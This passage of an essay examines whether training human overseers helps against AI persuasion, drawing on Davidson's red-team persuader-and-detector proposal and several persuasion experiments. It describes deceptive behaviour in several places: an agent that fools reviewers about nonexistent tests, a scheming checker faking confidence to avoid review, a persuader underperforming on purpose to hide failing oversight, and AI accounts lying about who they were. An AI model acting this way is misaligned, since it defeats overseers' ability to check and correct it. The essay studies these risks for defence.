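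Like a human judge, an AI checker has some chance p of being fooled by any given argument, and a persuader that can run a copy of the checker can try thousands of arguments against it overnight. Practising on a person is slower and more expensive. The search argument therefore supports putting effort into interpretability and control rather than training human overseers only if those methods are harder for a persuader to search against, which the argument doesn't show.

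### A break-even calculation

Forecasts of how much time is left for training to be useful vary widely. In his Toronto lecture, Christiano said he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months, though he has no quantitative model behind this. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in November, summarised his view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

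In December 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

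These forecasts suggest trying windows of six, 13 and 36 months: the near end of Christiano's range, the time left until 2028, and Christiano's three years. If training prevents E errors a month for M months, and the best alternative use of the same hours would prevent B errors in total, training is the better investment when

$$E \times M > B$$

In an illustrative case, a team of 20 reviewers receives 100 bad proposals a month. The organisation could give each reviewer a half-hour lesson, which would help the team catch two more bad proposals a month, or a 40-hour course, which would help it catch ten more. The best alternative to training prevents one error for every eight hours spent on it.

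| | Half-hour lesson | 40-hour course |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff time | 10 hours | 800 hours |
| Errors the alternative would prevent | 1.25 | 100 |
| Errors training prevents in 6 months | 12 | 60 |
| Errors training prevents in 13 months | 26 | 130 |
| Errors training prevents in 36 months | 72 | 360 |
| Time to break even | 19 days | 10 months |

The lesson beats the alternative over every window. The course beats it over 13 months but not over six, so the decision depends on a forecast that nobody can make precisely. Even over 13 months, the course does worse than the alternative if its benefit fades steadily to nothing, because it then prevents 65 errors instead of 130. Spending three months designing the course would also halve what it achieves in a six-month window.

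The windows only roughly indicate how long human review will stay useful, because none of the forecasters was predicting that. Minimal AGI in Legg's sense matches a typical person, so a trained specialist may still be able to check its work. He expects full AGI, which would match the best human thinkers, three to six years after minimal AGI. But a lesson about one model's habits could be useless within weeks if a new model replaces that one.

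People also disagree about whether to plan for a short critical period. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, disputes that most alignment work will happen in a window of six to 12 months. It argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, which more intelligent models don't supply by themselves. Trained people could plausibly be part of that capacity.

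A short useful life counts against training only if the alternative stays useful for longer. The table assumes that the alternative prevents the same number of errors however soon the models change, but an AI checker built to catch the faults of today's models may go out of date along with the reviewers' training. If both last equally long, the organisation only has to compare how many errors each prevents a month for the same cost. Research that carries over from one generation of models to the next is a stronger alternative. Hubinger hopes that interpretability, for example, could keep working as models become more capable.

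The case against training is therefore much weaker for short lessons than for long courses. A half-hour lesson doesn't need three years, or even three months, to justify the time it takes. But it does need to help reviewers tell good proposals from bad ones, because even ten hours of staff time may be too much to spend on a lesson that mainly leads them to reject more good proposals.

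## The case for training people and AI detectors together

Some researchers reject the break-even calculation's assumption that every hour spent training people is lost to other defences, because the same research can serve both. An experiment that shows how an AI system talks people into wrong answers can supply both examples for a training course and training data for an AI checker.

Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2023) sets out the fullest version of this idea, and credits many of its parts to conversations with the researcher Carl Shulman. Davidson compares the approach to finding and patching security holes in software, except that the holes are in human judgment. AI systems would do most of the searching. Overseers who recognise manipulation could avoid rewarding it in training, and could stop an AI system that tries to gain power by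 manipulating the people around it.

### How the proposal works

Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, in roughly equal numbers. They then reward an AI system, the persuader, each time it convinces a person that a statement is true. The reward is the same whether the statement is true or false, so the persuader will learn to manipulate people if that works. The researchers therefore keep it in a secure environment.

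In the pull request example, the persuader would be a coding agent that earns reward whenever a reviewer believes its description. Suppose it learns that reviewers believe nonexistent tests are real if the description names each one.

The statements could come from science or history and be tested on online workers, which would be easy to run but might reveal only general tricks. Davidson prefers statements close to the AI system's real work, such as explanations of why it wrote code in a certain way, and would test them on the people who oversee it. Ideally, the overseers would see these cases during ordinary work, without knowing that deception was more likely than usual. To establish which claims are true, researchers could investigate a random sample of those an AI critic had disputed and keep the ones they could settle with high confidence.

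A second AI system, the analyser, studies the conversations and describes the techniques that worked. A description is good enough if a person with plenty of time, and some help from simpler AI systems, could use it to tell whether a passage contains the technique. The person doesn't have to find the technique alone. It is much harder to notice that the word "important" has changed its meaning halfway through an argument than to recognise an appeal to emotion, but a careful reader can confirm the change once someone points it out.

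Overseers then learn the techniques. Davidson says little about this step beyond suggesting that developers design courses and test whether the courses make people less vulnerable to particular techniques. The reviewer might study several false descriptions that fooled colleagues, and learn to open the test file even when a description gives specific names. This resembles inoculation, except that the examples come from an AI system that did fool people, so the trainer doesn't have to guess what might. The exercises could also help an organisation select its judges by showing which overseers are hardest to fool.

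Developers also train detectors, which are narrow AI systems that recognise the listed techniques. A detector could send an overseer private warnings, like the warden that Wachowiak and colleagues built, or lower a model's reward for manipulative answers. It could also report how much more often a technique T appears in arguments for false claims than in arguments for true ones. That ratio changes the odds that a claim is false:

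$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid T)}{P(\text{true}\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid \text{false})}{P(T\mid \text{true})}\times\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

If 5% of descriptions are false, and the detector finds a technique that is three times as common in false ones, the chance that this description is false rises to about 14%. The reviewer then has good reason to open the test file but little reason to reject the request, because rejecting every description with this flag would mean rejecting about six true ones for each false one. So even with a good detector, overseers have to learn how much a warning should change their judgment.

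Finally, people check random samples of the detectors' work. They can do this because a person can recognise every technique on the list. Random samples could miss rare failures, as Davidson acknowledges for a similar check on debates.

The people who check a detector may also disagree with each other. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied conversations in which an AI system or a person argued for an assigned answer. Two of the researchers independently labelled what each side did. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.36 on which conversations contained misleading statements, and at least 0.48 on every other label. An AI model then labelled all 3,563 conversations and agreed with the two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, so automatic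 labelling seems feasible. But a spot-check can't show that a detector is wrong about misleading statements if the checkers don't agree on what is misleading.

AI detectors have weaknesses too. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did well at spotting appeals to fear, while the open models Llama 3 and Mistral often missed equivocation, or shifting a word's meaning. Those models are now old, but missing information may be a more lasting problem. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that AI judges missed manipulation on factual questions when they couldn't see the source documents. The paper also suggests teaching people common tactics and training monitors on questions with known answers.

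Davidson would repeat the whole cycle. In the next round, the persuader faces people helped by the new detectors, so it has to find techniques that aren't on the list. The rounds continue until it stops finding any, and start again with each new generation of AI. Developers never release the persuader. If this works, the detectors will already have been trained on a technique by the time a released model finds it.

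Repeating the cycle partly addresses the worry that lessons go out of date within months, because developers can retrain a detector without retraining every overseer. But the experiments still need human participants, and Davidson doubts that a cautious developer with a three-month lead over its rivals would have time to set up the experiments from scratch. He suggests making them part of the developer's normal work in advance.

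### Techniques that favour the truth

Honest persuaders also use techniques on the analyser's list, so overseers can't simply distrust every technique on it. Davidson calls a technique symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods about as well as of truths. Flattery is probably symmetric, because a persuader can praise the listener whatever the claim. Asymmetric techniques work much better for true claims than for false ones. Davidson's example is deductive reasoning. A deductive argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a faulty step, which a careful listener has a chance of finding.

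Training overseers to discount only neutral techniques could improve their discernment, because they can still learn from good arguments. A general warning about manipulation might only make people more suspicious.

It isn't always obvious whether a technique favours the truth, even one that sounds as if it should, such as giving people many relevant facts. In one experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was free to lie. The model raised belief by about 12 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by about 13 when it argued against.

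In the next experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate information. It then raised belief in the theories by less than 5 points but still lowered it by about 11. Presenting many apparent facts was roughly neutral between truth and falsehood when the model could invent them, but favoured the truth once most of them had to be accurate. Even so, the model still moved people toward theories, nearly all of which were false. About 6% of the claims it made for the theories were still clearly false, but selective use of accurate facts could also explain some of the effect. A long list of supporting facts is therefore weak evidence for an overseer until someone has checked them.

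Detectors also need to distinguish how often a technique accompanies false claims from how well it persuades people. The AI persuaders that Jones and colleagues studied were more likely to make remarks such as "that's a common thought" when arguing for a false answer, but they were less likely to succeed when they made them. When a persuader flattered the other person in its first message, its odds of winning them over were about 2.5 times as high, though flattery wasn't assigned at random, so the study couldn't show that it was the cause. A detector could use remarks like "that's a common thought" as a clue that a claim is false, while an overseer has more to gain from learning to resist flattery.

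Mathematics seemed to be a sign of truth in the same conversations. The odds that an AI persuader used it were about 2.6 times as high when its assigned answer was correct as when it was wrong. But if overseers trust mathematics, a persuader could exploit that trust by writing bad mathematics.

Davidson expects his training cycle to produce this kind of imitation. The persuader will use truth-favouring techniques when it defends a true claim, because detectors treat them as a good sign, and it will imitate them when it lies. The outcome then depends on whether the persuader's faking improves faster than the detectors' ability to spot it. Davidson assumes that the persuader tries to win only the current conversation. A persuader that planned ahead might avoid truth-favouring techniques even when telling the truth, so that the detectors never learned to recognise them.

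### What the catalogue might miss, and who might use it

In the comments on Davidson's post, Wei Dai asked whether the method would work for philosophy. The persuader needs statements that researchers know to be true or false, and philosophy has few. People also disagree about what counts as a good philosophical argument, so nobody could label the manipulative ones with confidence. Some tricks might work only on philosophical topics, and training on other subjects would not reveal them.

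Lukas Finnveden replied that people could learn which habits of thought work on questions with clear answers, then apply those habits to questions that lack them. He thought humans probably became able to do philosophy this way, because evolution and culture favored reasoning that worked on practical problems. Dai agreed that this might help, but thought philosophical reasoning could depend partly on a kind of thinking that practical questions don't exercise.

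The disagreement also matters for ordinary oversight, because a research director deciding whether a safety project is promising has no known answer to check against, and neither would Bowman's panel of trained judges. Practice on settled questions will help with unsettled ones only if the same tricks appear in both. An organisation could partly test whether the practice carries over by training people on one subject and scoring them on a very different one that also has known answers.

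Roger Dearnaley objected that a catalogue of effective techniques would be dangerous in human hands, since criminals, autocrats and advertisers could all use it. He also couldn't see how to teach the public to resist the techniques without revealing them. He compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and suggested that it might be best to burn the results. David Johnston raised a milder concern, asking whether the research would create deceptive methods that nobody would otherwise have developed.

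Davidson had listed leaks as a risk in the post, but nobody in the discussion answered Dearnaley's objection directly. It counts more against courses than against detectors. A company can run a detector on its own computers without publishing what it looks for, but it can't teach thousands of graders and expect the material to stay secret. Once the material is online, it may also enter the next models' training data, and the detectors would then lose their head start. A small panel of overseers could keep a secret more easily. Secrecy hardly matters for common tricks such as flattery, because manipulators already know them.

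Another objection, which Davidson accepts, is that people may be unable to recognise future persuasion techniques. He guesses that his method might let people supervise AI systems trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they could otherwise manage, but doubts that it would work for a system with an IQ of 400. Developers could train detectors on patterns that no person understands, but then people couldn't check whether those detectors still worked in a new setting. If people kept losing to a persuader whose techniques nobody could describe, that would at least warn researchers that human oversight was failing, although a misaligned persuader could prevent this warning by performing badly on purpose.

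Some manipulation can't be detected in any single message. Davidson gives the example of a chatbot that undermines a group by never saying anything good about it. Neither an overseer nor a detector would find anything wrong in one conversation, but researchers could find the pattern by comparing many answers about different groups.

### Giving each judgment to the more reliable judge

Davidson's proposal has a person and a detector look at the same argument. When the two grade separately, as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, proposed, each judgment goes instead to whichever is more reliable on it. If h(x) is the chance that a person judges item x correctly and a(x) is the chance that an AI system does, the average accuracy of this arrangement is

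$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(h(x),a(x))\right] \ge \max\left(\mathbb{E}[h(x)],\,\mathbb{E}[a(x)]\right)$$

If each item goes to whichever judge, human or AI, is stronger on it, the pair does at least as well as the better judge alone, and does better if each is stronger on some items. Nobody knows for certain which judge is stronger on a given item, so *Human-AI complementarity* uses the AI system's confidence as a guide. The system rates the same sentence 50 times, and its confidence is the share of valid ratings that agree. A person takes over when that share is low. In the paper's fact-checking test, the combination was more accurate than people or AI alone. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) still treats success on realistic tasks as an open question.

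Dividing the work changes which training is worthwhile. Suppose an organisation has 800 routine items and 200 hard ones, and can raise people's accuracy by ten percentage points on either set.

| Arrangement | Accuracy on routine items | Accuracy on hard items | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 60% | 880 |
| People alone | 80% | 70% | 780 |
| Routine items to AI, hard items to people | 95% | 70% | 900 |
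| The same, after training people on routine items | 95% | 70% | 900 |
| The same, after training people on hard items | 95% | 80% | 920 |

Training people on routine items achieves nothing here, because they would still be less accurate than the AI system and would never see those items. The whole benefit comes from training them on the fifth of the work where the AI system is weak. That fifth will change as models improve, so the training would have to change too.

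An AI checker's confidence is a less reliable guide to which verdicts people should review when the AI system might be deceptive. A checker may be highly confident even when a persuader has fooled it, and a scheming checker could fake confidence to avoid human review. *Human-AI complementarity* cites possible scheming as one reason not to trust AI raters fully. An organisation could also send people a random share of the confident verdicts, but those people would then still need some skill at routine items.

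Bridgers, Jain and colleagues also argue that people will always have a part in judgments about human values, since a value nobody holds isn't a human value. One reader of their post objected that people give inconsistent answers, and that a capable enough AI system could predict a committee's decision without the committee meeting. The reader added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a prediction of one. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. A small, heavily trained panel like Bowman's could do that.

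Overseers who use AI help also have to learn not to defer to it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that people given a persuasive explanation with an answer might always accept the answer. The design of the AI helper also matters. In the fact-checking test, raters relied on the helper too much when they saw its verdict and reasoning, but not when they saw only the evidence it had found.

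The two proposals partly conflict, because Davidson would teach people and detectors the same list of techniques, while complementarity depends on the two making different mistakes. Suppose a detector misses 20% of manipulative messages and a trained reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 6% of the messages get past both. If the reviewer misses everything the detector misses, 20% get past. A course that only repeats the detector's list would push the share that gets through toward 20%. People would add more by learning to do what the detector can't, such as opening the test file when the detector is given only the description, or knowing the login code well enough to notice what the agent left out.

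## How far AI persuaders outperform people

Training would have to prepare overseers for AI systems that are already better than champion debaters at persuading people in text. The strongest evidence comes from four preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

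In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, and only change in agreement beyond the control group's counted as persuasion.

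| Human persuaders | Experience | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None required | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected online workers | The best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at a major international competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

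The debaters, four of them world champions, picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, practised on real participants and could win £1,000. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). When the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, none exceeded the AI average. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

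In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people may decide differently about larger sums.

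Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters for an election months away, but it won't help an overseer who approves a request minutes after reading the argument for it.

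### Coaching and a speed limit

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written instead.

After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (interval -0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. The 4.6 in the table differs because it pools the AI results from three experiments.

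Hackenburg and colleagues coached human persuaders and concluded that "Training humans does not appear to close that gap", meaning the gap between human and AI persuaders. They didn't train the participants who judged the arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can learn to resist AI persuasion.

Coaching might also help a judge more than it helped the debaters, whose main handicap seems to have been writing speed. They averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval -1.7 to 1.6). Eight hours of coaching can't teach people to write five times as much, but a judge only has to find the false claim, which doesn't require keeping up with the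 AI's writing.

An AI model with no limit on the length or speed of its messages made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a 14-minute chat. Hackenburg and colleagues think this volume of information explains most of AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. But the AI with the limit made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, and was no more persuasive than they were, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The limit also changed length and speed together, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

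Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. For oversight, this is more worrying than the size of AI's lead over debaters, because it suggests that readers can't rely on their instincts to spot false claims. But these participants were discussing politics for a flat fee of about £12 an hour, and nobody had asked them to check anything.

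Knowing the subject may help a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But the lead only measures how much more persuasive AI was than people, so it doesn't establish how much knowledge protected participants from the AI itself.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In an earlier and larger set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in 2025 had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compares ways of making a model more persuasive.

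| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main training run (predicted from the trend) | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o that differed only in its later training | 3.5 points |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 points |
| The same, added to leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
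| Tailoring the argument to the listener | 0.4 points |

The reward model works much like the one in RLHF, except that it predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's belief. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't have to be a leading model. Choosing among the drafts added only a couple of points, but the drafts all followed the same instructions and may not have differed much.

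The models were also more persuasive in conversation. A chat with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and a chat with GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more than its message did. A pull request description is more like the message. Reviewers who question the agent about its work might learn something, but they also give it the more persuasive format.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Human and automated fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a model with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would move people 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is about seven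 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average setup.

The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. So a developer who rewards a model for being convincing may get false claims without asking for them. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training one group of models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were also more accurate than the human persuaders.

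### Persuasion towards wrong answers

An overseer's verdict, unlike a political attitude, can be factually wrong. The closest experiment to this is a paid quiz that Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, visual or logical illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader who argued for an assigned answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. The assigned answer was right about half the time, as in consultancy. Quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful", and they weren't allowed to search the web or use AI tools.

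| | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it argued for a falsehood. Its two results average about 69%, so people who listened to a persuader that was wrong half the time were about as accurate as people working alone.

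Most AI systems that people oversee are right much more often than that. Let q be the share of cases in which the persuader argues for the wrong answer, and suppose its effect in each kind of case stays the same. Compared with working alone, listening changes accuracy by

$$12.2(1-q) - 15.1q$$

percentage points. This stays positive until q reaches about 45%. If a system argues for the wrong answer in only 2% of cases, listening raises accuracy by almost 12 points overall, even though the quiz taker does 15 points worse on that 2%. An organisation that tracks only the average would conclude that its overseers should trust the system more. That would be reasonable if the errors were harmless, and dangerous if a deceptive system saved its lies for the few cases that mattered most.

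Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, people chose Claude's assigned answer about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's, and the gap narrowed by about one point with each further question. Claude's success rate fell mainly when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 points a question. When it argued for right answers, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Human persuaders had no such decline in either case.

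Participants became more discerning within ten questions, without any training. They seem to have learned from noticing when Claude was arguing for a wrong answer. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer it was arguing against, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so the pattern needs a fresh test. They found a similar decline for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, in a second experiment. Both models repeated the same rhetorical devices more than people did, which may explain the declines by making their tactics easier to spot.

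Quiz takers had unusually good conditions for learning this, because about half the arguments they heard were for a wrong answer. An overseer for whom only one argument in fifty is wrong would have far fewer chances to catch one, and less reason to check.

### Arguing back at an AI

An overseer normally knows that an AI wrote the argument. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are facing an AI. If that is right, overseers may be easier to persuade than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, who didn't know what they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

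Other evidence makes it less clear how knowing that the source is AI affects persuasion. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* reports little sign that ChatGPT's persuasiveness depended on people identifying the source as AI. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 adults made a choice about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They grew more confident when a chatbot agreed with them. When it disagreed, their confidence didn't fall significantly, and they were more likely to see the chatbot as machine-like.

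These results don't necessarily conflict with Tomaino's, because people may not argue with a machine they have already dismissed. In everyday oversight, agreeing too readily is probably the larger risk. A reviewer with eleven requests waiting hopes the agent has done the job, and the agent's description confirms that hope.

### Influence outside experiments

If AI models persuade this well, campaigns and governments ought to be getting results with them. Tadepalli (2026) looked for such results in November's US midterm elections in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, and they lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas effective Republican persuasion should have led the polls to overestimate them.

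The polling argument is fairly weak because many things move elections and an advertisement isn't a conversation. Tadepalli's figures for campaign chatbots are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters who received a chatbot's text messages replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand recipients. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread.

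Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On those figures, AI keeps a fairly modest advantage outside the laboratory.

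Linch describes a counterexample from outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users, partly by lying about who was writing; one posed as a trauma counsellor. But the readers had asked for arguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention first. Overall, Linch places current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

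The sceptics' main point applies much less to overseers than to voters. A voter can ignore a text message, but reading what the AI system wrote is part of an overseer's job. An overseer who reviews code also seldom has a firm opinion about a pull request before opening it. In both respects, the reviewer is more like a participant in an experiment than a voter. A tired reviewer may skip the description, but that is no protection if they approve the request anyway.

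### Attitudes and verdicts

A participant who moves 13 points towards a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls results like these good news for human rationality, because evidence and argument persuaded people. But an overseer who approves a pull request because they wrongly believe it contains tests has made a mistake. Nobody can convert a 4.6-point lead over debaters into a number of extra wrong approvals, because the policy questions had no correct answers. The same is true of the donations to Save the Children.

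The political experiments are most relevant to overseers who decide from the AI system's account alone. Those overseers are in much the same position as participants who read dozens of claims and couldn't sense which were false. No participant was asked to check the evidence directly, as a reviewer does by opening the test file. *The levers of political persuasion* is more relevant to developers, since it measures how a model's training and instructions change what an overseer will later read.

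Only the quiz measured how often people with a financial reason to be right reached wrong verdicts. Its 15-point loss is the best available estimate of how much a deceptive AI persuader can lower unaided judgment. The loss could be smaller for a working overseer, who can run the code, whereas quiz takers couldn't look anything up. It could also be larger, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old and the quiz takers had been warned that the advice might be unhelpful. A closer test would have a current model lie, in perhaps one case in fifty, to reviewers who have the files in front of them.

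## Whether training protects people from AI persuasion

A four-sentence warning can roughly halve how far an AI model shifts people's political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this kind of forewarning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

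In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with the newer Grok 4.5. They gave their opinion, talked with the model for at least three exchanges, and gave their opinion again. The model argued against their starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points out of 100 toward the model's side. The warnings reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some participants were also told which side the model would take, but this made no clear difference.

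The 48% reduction amounted to only about 2 points out of 100, but the percentage may understate the warning's effect. People who start with an extreme opinion tend to give a milder one when asked again. Here that drift counted as persuasion, because the model was usually arguing in the same direction. A warning would not be expected to reduce the drift, so it may have prevented more than 48% of the actual persuasion. Participants' general trust in AI hardly changed, which suggests that the warning made them more careful about this conversation but not more distrustful of AI in general.

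Warnings can also keep people from giving up mistaken beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, had three rounds to change their minds. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. This warning cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among participants who saw it, 22% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 34% of those who received no warning.

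The warned participants wrote more and argued more with the model. A trainer might hope for that response, but in this case the model was telling the truth. The warning also appealed to party loyalty, which someone reviewing login code has little reason to feel, so the 28% may not apply to overseers.

### Lessons that take longer

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that telling people about AI's failings isn't enough and that they need to experience being fooled. He built a course on this idea, but says its use against AI distortion has not been tested empirically. Several experiments have tested approaches between a warning and a full course.

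*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between responses as a reward model would. They also see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

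Each of the 274 participants then dealt with one of three GPT-4o agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money out of them by any means, and the third steered them toward a featured hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 37%. The estimate is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also had no real money at stake.

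The tutorial also raised scores on a questionnaire about AI knowledge, but people with higher scores weren't measurably harder to persuade. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that overseers who do well on an AI literacy test will resist an AI persuader.

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, trained people with a chatbot that presented misconceptions about topics such as dental hygiene and binge drinking and helped them work out what was wrong. All 61 participants completed four conditions, each on a different topic: talking with the chatbot, reading an accurate essay, writing their own rebuttals, and no training. They then read a convincing but misleading essay. After the chatbot lesson, their certainty about the true claim fell by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 2.18 points without training.

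This apparently strong protection disappeared when the researchers accounted for some topics being much easier to attack than others and some people being much easier to sway. The chatbot's estimated benefit was then 0.32 points, which could easily have been chance. The persuasion also came from a fixed essay, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lesson would help against an AI model that replies.

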